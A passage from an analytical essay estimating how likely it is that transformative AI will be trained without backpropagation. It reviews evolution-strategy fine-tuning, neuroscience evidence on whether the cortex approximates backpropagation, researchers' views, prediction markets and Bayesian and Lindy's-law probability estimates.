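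This can't be the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of models up to 20 times larger, where the alignment was lower still. The effective dimension probably matters more. A pretrained model already has the features a new task needs, so a few directions in weight space may account for most of the possible improvement. Qiu and colleagues mention earlier evidence of this kind as a possible reason why such small populations work. A network with random starting weights has no such features, so training has to build them throughout the network.

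Training with evolution strategies also used far less information than the backpropagation that preceded it. In the replication, evolution strategies got close to their best Countdown score after about 200 updates with 30 copies each, or about 6,000 scores in total. A model with 1.5 billion weights can't have learned English or arithmetic from so few numbers, so the updates can only have adjusted how it uses what it had already learned through backpropagation.

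Backpropagation has a smaller advantage in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. When a model receives one reward for a whole answer, GRPO and perturbation methods both have to estimate from noisy random samples which changes would raise the reward. In pretraining, every token has its own error, and a single backward pass turns millions of these errors into an exact gradient for the batch. A perturbation method adds the errors up into one number per forward pass, which loses the information about individual tokens. A result showing that evolution strategies match reinforcement learning at fine-tuning is therefore very weak evidence that they could replace backpropagation in pretraining.

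## Does the brain show that a scalable alternative exists?

None of the alternatives has trained a useful large language model from scratch, but the brain learns harder things, apparently without backpropagation. The argument that an alternative must therefore exist has four steps:

1. The human brain learns language, science and much else.
2. It cannot run textbook backpropagation.
3. So some other learning procedure works at a very large scale.
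4. So engineers may find that procedure and use it to train transformative AI.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step of the argument, that the brain is a very large network that learns, but the other steps are weaker. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, 400 times the number of weights in a 250-billion-weight language model. People also learn skills such as reading and algebra, which are much too recent for evolution to have built in.

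### Could the cortex approximate backpropagation?

The biologist Francis Crick raised the best-known objection in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), where he complained that most of the new neural nets were unrealistic in important respects. Backpropagation seemed to need information to travel rapidly backward along the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, which he thought very unlikely. Grossberg (1987) had compared backpropagation with rival models of learning in *Competitive Learning*, and objected to its weight transport.

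These objections count against the brain using an exact copy of backpropagation, but a different circuit could still produce nearly the same updates. *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro et al., 2020) argues that the cortex may do this through differences in activity. The cortex has many connections from higher areas to lower ones. If activity in the higher areas shifts towards a better answer, the shift spreads down these connections. Each synapse can then change according to how much its receiving neuron's activity changed, so neurons need no separate channel for errors.

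In the three-weight chain, suppose a nudge moves the output from 3 to 2.99. If the backward connections have the same weights as the forward ones, this change of −0.01 lowers the upper activation by 0.005 and the lower one by 0.015. Multiplying each change by the activation below it gives weight changes of −0.015, −0.01 and −0.06. These are proportional to the true gradient, (1.5, 1, 6).

The paper's appendix proves this for networks that meet two conditions. The backward weights must match the forward ones, and when there is no nudge, the top-down input must exactly reproduce the existing activity. (The example avoids the second condition by sending down only the change.) In a linear chain, the second condition would require the upper two weights to be 1 or −1, much like the restriction in GAIT-prop. A real cortex could meet both conditions only roughly.

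Lillicrap and colleagues also answer the objection that neurons communicate in spikes rather than numbers. They treat a series of spikes as a noisy reading of the neuron's firing rate. A synapse could estimate the change in that rate by comparing activity just before and after an incoming spike. The estimate would be very noisy, but gradient descent tolerates noise that averages out, as Moskovitz and colleagues found on ImageNet.

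Learning from sequences is harder to explain. The standard method, backpropagation through time, requires every neuron to store its activity from many past moments for use in a backward pass. The 2020 paper concedes that it is hard to see how the cortex could do this, and suggests approximations such as synapses that keep a fading trace of recent activity. This is a large gap, because speech, movement and planning all unfold over time.

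The paper ends with the argument that gradients work so well in deep networks that evolution would probably have favoured brains that get as close as possible to computing them (quoted in Yuan, 2020, *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*). That is plausible, but it doesn't show that evolution could have produced a good approximation.

If this view is right, the brain gets the gradient without backpropagation. That would be encouraging for equilibrium propagation and learned feedback weights, but it would provide little support for doing without gradients. There are many candidate mechanisms. The 2016 review *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* already listed at least five, all of which use feedback connections to carry errors.

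### What experiments have found

The activity-difference theory predicts that a synapse strengthens when activity rises and weakens when it falls. The older Hebbian theory predicts that the strongest activity causes the most strengthening, whether or not it is changing. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested the two predictions in slices of mouse brain. They stimulated the inputs to a neuron at 25 or 50 pulses per second in each half of a 200-millisecond window, and gave the neuron itself a matching low or high current.

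| Activity in the two halves | Response after 30–35 minutes (before = 1) | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High, then low | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| Low throughout | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High throughout | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

The results fit the activity-difference theory. Rising and falling activity had clearly different effects, although the total stimulation was the same. The difference between the effects of rising and constantly high activity is the most direct evidence against the Hebbian theory, but it is less certain because it is only about twice its standard error.

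The experiment falls well short of being critical support for the idea that the neocortex learns by backpropagation, which is how Jang and colleagues see it. The slices came from the hippocampus, not the neocortex, and the researchers imposed the changes in activity themselves. The theory requires synapses that respond to changes, but it also requires the brain to produce changes that carry the right errors. Randall O'Reilly, one of the four authors, helped develop the theory.

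The most direct comparison of backpropagation with human brain activity, however, points to a mismatch. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) used existing recordings of people looking at photographs. Eight people had each seen 10,000 images during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates brain activity. Four others had seen 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the timing of that activity.

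The researchers ran images through DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels, and recorded each layer's forward activations and backpropagated gradients. They then fitted linear formulas to predict the brain's response to an image from either the activations or the gradients. If the brain does something like backpropagation, the gradients should predict brain activity, but at a later time than the activations do. They should also match activity in higher brain areas before lower ones, just as gradients pass from the model's later layers to its earlier ones.

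The gradients of DINOv3 and seven other vision models predicted brain activity. They explained some activity that the forward activations did not, mainly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. But their order over time and across brain areas did not fit backpropagation. The gradients of all DINOv3's layers matched the MEG signal best at the same moment, when the last layer's forward activations also matched it best. In the fMRI data, deeper layers' forward activations matched areas further from the primary visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.35. For gradients, the correlation was −0.27, so the pattern was, if anything, reversed.

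Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks probably learn similar representations through fundamentally different mechanisms. Their results are good evidence that the brain lacks an orderly downward sweep of gradients like DINOv3's, but weaker evidence against gradient-based learning in general. A gradient depends on the loss, so a brain with a different objective would have different gradients even if it ran backpropagation exactly. The researchers acknowledge that their recordings can't resolve individual synapses or the layers within the cortex. Nobody measured whether the volunteers learned anything from the pictures.

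The positive finding is also ambiguous, because an image that produces large gradients may just be unusual, and unusual images could hold a person's attention for longer.

Theories of backpropagation in the cortex also disagree about where to look for the error. In the theory that Jang and colleagues tested, the error is only a change in ordinary activity. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, propose a model with separate error neurons, motivated by responses to unexpected stimuli that researchers have recorded in several species. An experiment that rules out one of these theories may not rule out the other. The second step of the argument therefore holds for textbook backpropagation, but we don't yet know whether the cortex approximates it.

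### How much does evolution supply?

A language model starts from random weights, but hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the newborn's brain. If the brain's abilities came mostly from evolution rather than from learning during life, the brain would be weaker evidence for a powerful learning rule.

Evolution can't have set the brain's connections one by one. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store about 750 megabytes. Even if all of it described the brain, that would be one bit for every 17,000 connections. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, estimated in his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that about 96% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that these parts start out with no useful information and acquire it during the person's life.

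But 750 megabytes is ample space to specify the brain's layout, its learning rules and the innate signals that determine what it learns. By comparison, the code that defines a transformer takes up a few kilobytes. Biological neurons are also more complicated than artificial ones. Al Mubasher and Awad note that cortical neurons process their inputs across branching dendrites, which lets each neuron compute more than a simple weighted sum. An engineer who discovered only how synapses change might therefore be missing most of what makes that learning rule work in the brain.

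### A different learning problem

The brain needs far less data than a language model. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while a leading model trains on trillions. Scardecchia cites the brain's efficiency with data and energy as a reason to look for its learning algorithm, as do Raugel and colleagues.

Some of this efficiency may come from something other than a better learning algorithm. People also see, touch and experiment, and they start with what evolution provided. The brain may also process each experience more thoroughly than a model that reads most of its text once.

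The brain also has far more connections relative to its experience than a large model has weights relative to its training data. A brain with 100 trillion connections has about 40,000 for every second of an 80-year life, while a model with 250 billion weights and ten trillion training tokens has 40 tokens for every weight. A learning rule that works well when connections are plentiful and experience is scarce could do badly when the reverse is true.

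The contrast in energy use is similar. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. If a GPU does about half a trillion useful operations per joule, training that model takes about 8 million kilowatt-hours, more than 2,000 times as much. But the brain gets this efficiency from slow, massively parallel hardware that stores its connections where it uses them. A learning procedure that needs many steps per example, such as equilibrium propagation, might run efficiently on that kind of hardware but be impractical on a GPU. So even a complete description of the brain's algorithm might not be a reason to stop using backpropagation on current chips.

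### Hinton's changing views

Geoffrey Hinton has argued several sides of this question. In 2007 he gave a workshop talk called *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, which the 2020 paper cites. But in September 2017 he told Steve LeVine of Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and said, "My view is throw it all away and start again" (quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*, 2017). He thought major progress would probably require entirely new methods. Other scientists at the same conference disagreed, and progress since then has come with backpropagation.

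In 2020 Hinton co-wrote *Backpropagation and the brain*, which argues that the cortex probably approximates the algorithm. His forward-forward paper of December 2022 again called backpropagation implausible as a model of the cortex, and also gave low-power analog hardware as a reason to replace it. He described "mortal computation", in which a network's weights work only on the analog device that learned them, so the knowledge is lost when the device fails. He did not expect forward-forward to replace backpropagation where power was not a concern.

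Brown writes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton left Google in May 2023 partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence relates to human intelligence. That month Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as the brain, so its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's.

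That comparison favours backpropagation because it measures knowledge per connection. Measuring knowledge per word of training text would favour the brain. But the argument from the brain gives engineers much less reason to look for the brain's procedure if they already have a better one for their machines.

### From existence to discovery

Even if the brain uses a procedure that is unlike backpropagation and better in some respects, engineers could take a very long time to find it. Grossberg and Crick raised their objections in the late 1980s, and almost four decades later neuroscientists still disagree about whether the cortex uses gradients at all. Raugel and colleagues think settling the question may take invasive recordings or animal experiments. Engineers could also find a good alternative without understanding the brain, but in that case the brain is only evidence that they might succeed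 and doesn't help predict when they would.

Byrnes is much more optimistic that researchers will find an alternative. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he argues that language models will not lead to superintelligence and that a brain-like approach eventually will. He expects the core of that approach to be fairly simple, so a small group might find it and need surprisingly little computing power to run it. If he is right, the slow progress of the alternatives on ImageNet is a poor guide to future progress, because the important advance could come suddenly from outside that line of research.

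However, his prediction concerns the whole design of a mind, including what it learns from and which innate signals steer it. The rule that adjusts individual connections is only one part of that design. Engineers who worked out the rest could well try backpropagation for that part first, since they know it best and their hardware already supports it.

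## How likely is it that transformative AI will be trained without backpropagation?

Transformative AI is defined only by its effect on the world, so it could in principle come from any training method. Most published forecasts are about a slightly different concept, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The two could arrive at different times, but forecasts of how people will train AGI are the closest available substitute for forecasts of how they will train transformative AI.

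Because developers pretrain a language model first and then put it through later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, "without backpropagation" can describe three events with very different odds:

1. Backpropagation-free training: no stage uses backpropagation.
2. Backpropagation-free pretraining: pretraining does without it, whatever happens afterwards.
3. A backpropagation-free later stage: at least one stage of learning after pretraining does without it.

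Training that avoids backpropagation completely also fits the other two descriptions, so it can't be more likely than either. Suppose someone gives backpropagation-free pretraining a 6% chance and thinks half the developers who managed it would still use backpropagation for fine-tuning. Their estimate for avoiding backpropagation completely should then be 3%.

Systems trained partly with backpropagation and partly with another method seem quite likely. One commenter on Byrnes's *Foom and doom 1* argues that developers might be able to combine a new brain-like method with existing language models, in which case backpropagation would still have trained some of the weights.

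Some cases are hard to classify. A network could use a new rule to learn from text written by older models that were trained with backpropagation. Backpropagation would then have contributed to the network's abilities without changing its weights. Such a network should count as backpropagation-free, because AI-written text is now so common that a stricter definition would exclude almost everything. A physical device that learned by equilibrium propagation should also count, although its updates would be nearly the same as backpropagation's.

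Sarkar and colleagues describe backpropagation as typical for both training and fine-tuning language models. According to the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, virtually all leading models still use stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches), and no proposed replacement has displaced it. In large networks, backpropagation computes the gradient that this method uses. Both sources describe general practice rather than how a particular company trained a particular model.

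The later stages of training may matter more than they used to. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025 that, according to people on Twitter, companies had begun to use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. This is hearsay, and much of that compute goes into generating long answers, which already takes only forward passes. But if it is right, replacing backpropagation in a later stage would be a bigger change than the word "fine-tuning" suggests.

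### Published forecasts and opinions

Manifold has a small play-money prediction market on almost exactly this question, *By the time we reach AGI, will backpropagation be used*. In October 2025 it stood at 74% for yes, with apparently only seven traders. Modified forms of backpropagation count as yes if they keep its global error signals and its use of the chain rule. Predictive coding with local errors counts as no, even though its best versions follow nearly the same gradient. The rules don't specify how the market resolves if a developer pretrains with backpropagation and then uses evolution strategies, so the remaining 26% covers a mixture of the three events. The market could also stay open until 2100, so someone who thinks 26% is far too high has little reason to tie up play money for decades to correct it.

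A second market, Manifold's *Is the brain's learning algorithm superior to backpropogation?*, stood at 80%, apparently with three traders. It resolves as yes if a system using the brain's algorithm beats the best backpropagation result on a major benchmark before 2033, or matches it with less than half the computation. If nobody works out the brain's algorithm, it resolves as neither yes nor no, so the 80% is a guess about how good the algorithm would be if someone found it. The chance that anyone finds it in time could still be very low.

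On the forecasting site Metaculus, 267 people answered Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In a copy from around October 2024, the median forecast was 95% and the mean was 84.8%, so a minority must have given much lower figures. The question is broader than whether AGI will be trained with backpropagation, because a deep network that learned by another rule would presumably still count as deep learning. The forecasts are therefore closer to an upper limit on the probability of backpropagation than to an estimate of it.

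Many people expect a new paradigm in AI without expecting a new learning rule. In the Manifold market *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*, the answer that a paradigm shift is needed had a 38% probability. The example given was JEPA, an architecture that learns to predict abstract descriptions of missing data instead of the data itself. Researchers train JEPA models with backpropagation.

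Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models, proposed JEPA. In April 2026 he said that language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). But he thinks the first AGI may still come from deep learning, the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander adds that Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

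Sutskever's views are harder to interpret. He told Patel that current models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that people's ability to learn recent inventions such as mathematics and coding suggests that a better machine learning principle exists. He said he had opinions about it but could not discuss them freely. The principle could be a new learning rule, but it could just as well be a new objective or source of training signals. He also said neurons might do more computation than people think, which would make human learning harder to imitate.

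Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects future AI still to consist of giant neural networks trained with gradient descent, according to the interview summary in Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. This is the closest thing to a direct prediction from a prominent researcher.

That leaves open how the networks would get their gradients. *Brains and backprop*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats whether the brain implements backpropagation as important for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. If it does, AI may already have the main idea it needs, and the remaining work is mostly engineering. A commenter replied that the question should be about gradient descent, since backpropagation is only an efficient way to calculate gradients. In a competitive market, for example, prices act roughly as gradients of production, and a supply chain passes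 them back from customers to suppliers without any central calculation. The commenter suggested that backpropagation might not be the most efficient method in a distributed system like this.

Nobody seems to have surveyed a large group of experts on whether backpropagation will last, so the odds have to come mainly from arguments.

### The case for low odds

A performance gap with backpropagation that grows with scale is especially bad for a method that would have to train transformative AI. Direct feedback alignment fell further behind as language models grew, layer-wise training fell behind as image tasks got harder, and a MeZO-style method almost stopped learning when used to pretrain 355 million weights.

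Filipovich and colleagues considered whether direct feedback alignment would beat backpropagation at every scale, only at large scale, only at small scale, or at no scale. It did worse at every scale they tested. The most interesting result for transformative AI would have been a method that does badly in small networks but improves faster with compute, because it would eventually overtake backpropagation. No one appears to have published an example of this.

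The methods that closed the gap with backpropagation mostly did so by approximating the gradient more accurately, so they can save memory, time or energy but offer hardly any new abilities. Even under the most generous assumption, direct feedback alignment would save no more than two thirds of the computation. A developer might save that much with newer chips or better data, without risking an unfamiliar method.

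This problem is worse if Sutskever's complaint about generalisation is right. If current models learn too little from each example, reproducing the same gradient more efficiently won't help. The new rule would have to differ from the gradient in some useful way, but the methods that differ most from it have generally done worst on large networks.

Recent AI history also suggests that the field can make major advances without replacing backpropagation. Alexander lists four landmarks on the way to current language models: modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and long chains of reasoning in 2024. These advances changed the network, the data or the objective, but the models were still trained with backpropagation. If transformative AI needs another advance of that size, that advance would probably keep backpropagation too.

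Chips and software also favour backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad think that bringing new learning rules up to the level of new architectures will probably require people to design the network, the rule and the hardware together. Researchers who change only one of the three could mistake a good idea for a failure, but changing all three is expensive before anyone knows whether the combination works.

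Companies also have little reason to take the risk while the existing method keeps improving. Alexander argues that new paradigms become useful when scaling up the old one stops improving results, which has not yet happened with language models. If progress did stall, he expects a few confused months in which companies try the ideas they already have. To be adopted, an alternative to backpropagation would have to be among those ideas and solve the problem that caused the stall. If the problem were a shortage of text, for example, a method that saved memory would not help.

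### The case for higher odds

Researchers have put far less work into alternatives to backpropagation than into other parts of deep learning. Al Mubasher and Awad's historical timeline shows dense clusters of recent milestones for architectures and chips, but only sparse alternatives for learning rules, such as feedback alignment, equilibrium propagation and forward-forward. Filipovich and colleagues used 16 to 32 GPUs to train what were at the time the largest models trained with direct feedback alignment. Sutskever told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and that everyone had started doing the same thing.

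But the alternatives have probably suffered less from a lack of computing power than from a shortage of people and time to tune them as thoroughly as backpropagation. In the same interview, Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet needed two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he equates to about two of today's. By that standard, the test of direct feedback on language models had enough hardware to reveal a breakthrough.

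A better reason for caution is that few studies compare methods at equal compute. Filipovich and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a method that scales better than backpropagation doesn't show that none exists. They mention promising results from greedy layer-wise training and other local methods that they did not test. It would be surprising if one of those methods scaled better than backpropagation on language models, but the published evidence doesn't rule it out.

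In 2026, Kerjan and colleagues used equilibrium propagation to come close to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet. This is the most encouraging recent result for the alternatives, and it shows that a method's poor record can be partly due to a lack of good experiments. But equilibrium propagation is so slow on GPUs that the result matters mainly for physical devices that would settle into equilibrium on their own. Researchers have built such devices from resistors, memristors (components whose resistance depends on past current) and elastic networks, but only at very small scales.

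Limits on energy could make physical devices more attractive. If a developer could not get enough electricity for a larger training run, it might accept a less accurate method in order to use hardware that needed a hundredth of the energy. But the developer could still use backpropagation, either by training a model digitally before running it on analog chips or by using physics-aware training. Energy limits therefore raise the odds of analog AI more than the odds of training without backpropagation.

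AI systems might also find new learning rules. The search is easy to automate, because a program can propose a rule, train a small network with it, measure the loss, and repeat the process thousands of times. Alexander expects research to speed up once AI systems contribute to it. But small tests have misled researchers in this field before. For example, local training beat backpropagation on Chen's synthetic tasks, then lost on real images. An automated search that scored rules on small networks could quickly produce many that fail in the same way.

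An AI system that could find a replacement for backpropagation, after forty years of work on training methods, might already be transformative, and it would probably have been trained with backpropagation. In that case, only its successors would use the new rule. AI research by AI systems is therefore a good reason to expect backpropagation to be replaced eventually, but a weaker reason to expect transformative AI to arrive without it. The same systems could also look for ways to improve training with backpropagation, where useful changes are probably easier to find.

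Investors are at least funding more varied research than they used to. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes researchers who doubt that scaling up language models is enough. Some blame the architecture, and others suspect that current training methods prevent models from learning as well as people do. SSI alone has raised $3 billion, which Sutskever considers enough to show whether its ideas work. It is unclear how much of this money goes into replacing backpropagation.

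### Why a later stage is more likely to change

The case for replacing backpropagation is much stronger after pretraining than during it. Researchers have already used evolution strategies to fine-tune models with billions of weights, and Sarkar and colleagues list several practical advantages besides lower memory use.

Evolution strategies require less communication between machines than backpropagation does. With backpropagation, machines that share the work have to combine their gradients. For a model with 14 billion weights, a full gradient takes up 28 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With evolution strategies, each machine can recreate the random perturbations itself, so it only needs to receive each copy's score. A thousand scores take up about 4 kilobytes.

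Evolution strategies can also train a model in the low-precision numbers it will use when it runs, whereas backpropagation needs special care with such numbers. And they can improve systems with parts that have no derivative. For example, if a language model writes a query and answers from the document a search engine returns, no gradient can pass through the search engine, but evolution strategies need only a score for the final answer.

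The switch is not inevitable, however. Reinforcement learning with backpropagation handles the same example by treating the query as an action and rewarding it if the answer is good. GRPO also did better than evolution strategies in most of the comparisons by Abdi and colleagues, and caused less forgetting. Developers would need a clear advantage in cost or quality to replace a method that works, and the evidence so far is mixed.

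The advantages also don't carry over well to pretraining, which needs much larger populations.

### How far should past failure move the estimate?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the record should count. Let $W$ mean that some alternative will pretrain transformative AI, and let $F$ mean that no alternative has matched backpropagation on a large language model so far. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $W$ after taking the failures into account:

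$$P(W \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(F \mid W)\,P(W) + P(F \mid \text{not } W)\,P(\text{not } W)}$$

Suppose the probability of $W$ was 10% before looking at the record. If no alternative will ever win, failure so far was nearly certain, say 95%. (The other 5% allows for a method that looks successful for a while and then fails at larger scales.) If an alternative will win, the probability of failure so far might have been 50%. The probability of $W$ after looking at the record is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.855), or about 5.5%.

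| Probability before the record | Chance of failure so far if an alternative will win | Probability after the record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 8.6% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 18% |

The middle column depends on how much success the research so far should have produced. Suppose there have been ten serious attempts, each with a 7% chance of revealing a future winner. The chance that all ten failed is $0.93^{10}$, or about 0.48. If each attempt had only a 2% chance, because it was small and badly tuned, that chance rises to 0.82. The figure should therefore be near 0.5 or lower for a reader who thinks the alternatives have been tested fairly, and near 0.8 for a reader who thinks they have received little effort.

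The probability should also be lower for existing methods than for undiscovered ones, because the repeated failures of plain feedback alignment on ImageNet are strong evidence against that method but little evidence against a rule nobody has thought of. Most of the remaining probability should therefore go to undiscovered rules and to recent methods whose behaviour at scale is still unknown.

The figure also depends on when transformative AI is trained. An alternative that will train it within five years should already be doing well on language models, so 0.2 or less would be reasonable. If the alternative won't be needed until the 2050s, failure today would not be surprising. Backpropagation became popular in 1986 but did not dominate image recognition until after AlexNet's success in 2012, so someone who judged it in 2005 by its record on large tasks would have underestimated it.

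It is easy to count the same evidence twice in a calculation like this. Someone who starts at 10% because backpropagation has beaten everything else so far has already used that record and should not lower the figure again for the same reason. A better starting point would be the odds they would give if they knew how the methods work but not how they had performed.

The same reasoning can also raise the odds. Suppose that before 2025 someone thought there was a 20% chance that a later stage of training would not use backpropagation. If evolution strategies were twice as likely to succeed at fine-tuning in a world where developers will adopt such methods as in one where they won't, that success doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, which is a probability of 33%.

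### How long would a replacement need?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by far more than the time it takes to develop a new training method. Alexander describes people who expect language models to reach AGI in about three to five years, the title of Web Directions' summary gives Karpathy's view that it is a decade away, and others expect it to take several decades. The chance that another method replaces backpropagation by then depends heavily on which forecast is right.

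Alexander estimates the waiting time for a new paradigm from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a long time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that something $T$ years old ends within the next $t$ years is

$$\frac{t}{T+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as deep learning within about five years. If one in five advances that important replaced backpropagation, the chance of a replacement within five years would be about 5%.

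The rule can also be applied to backpropagation directly, although the result depends on the starting date:

| Time until transformative AI | Chance of a replacement, counting from 1986 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% | 26% |
| 10 years | 20% | 42% |
| 25 years | 38% | 64% |

Counting from 1986 seems more reasonable, because researchers have been looking for alternatives for most of that time. But the rule ignores what is known about those alternatives. It also estimates only the chance that a replacement appears, and a new method would still have to be adopted for the largest training runs before transformative AI arrived.

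Alexander thinks this last step could be quick. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers for large training runs now exist. This argument is persuasive for a method that runs well on GPUs, but it doesn't apply to one that needs analog hardware, because somebody would first have to turn small laboratory devices into a reliable product and mass-produce it.

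Even if the new rule runs on GPUs, developers would have to learn how to choose settings as models grow, write efficient software and find out which architectures suit the rule. The commenter on *Foom and doom 1* says that a 30-page guide could explain much of what makes modern language models work, but that developing those models took many years of research. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* is more optimistic about a method copied from the brain. It estimates a more than 25% chance that developers could go from understanding the brain's algorithm to training transformative AI in under ten years. Those ten years would start only once someone understands the algorithm, which may be a long way off.

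If scaling up takes three years, the estimates that count from 1986 fall from 11% to 5% if transformative AI arrives in five years, from 20% to 15% if it arrives in ten, and from 38% to 35% if it arrives in twenty-five. The delay matters much less the further away transformative AI is.

Even the reduced figures look too high for the next decade, because no known alternative has yet pretrained a competitive language model of even modest size. A reasonable guess for the chance of pretraining without backpropagation is 1% or 2% if transformative AI arrives within five years, around 5% if it takes ten, and 10% to 20% if it takes twenty-five. A twenty-five-year wait would allow more time to find a new learning rule, and would also suggest that current methods had run into a serious obstacle.

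Avoiding backpropagation at every stage is perhaps half as likely in each case, since developers could still fine-tune with it on any hardware that allows backpropagation. Manifold's 26% therefore seems too high unless transformative AI is many decades away.

There is perhaps a 20% chance that a later stage of training will not use backpropagation, and this estimate depends less on when transformative AI arrives. Evolution strategies can already fine-tune large models on existing hardware, so developers could adopt them within months if they turned out to be cheaper or better than reinforcement learning with backpropagation.
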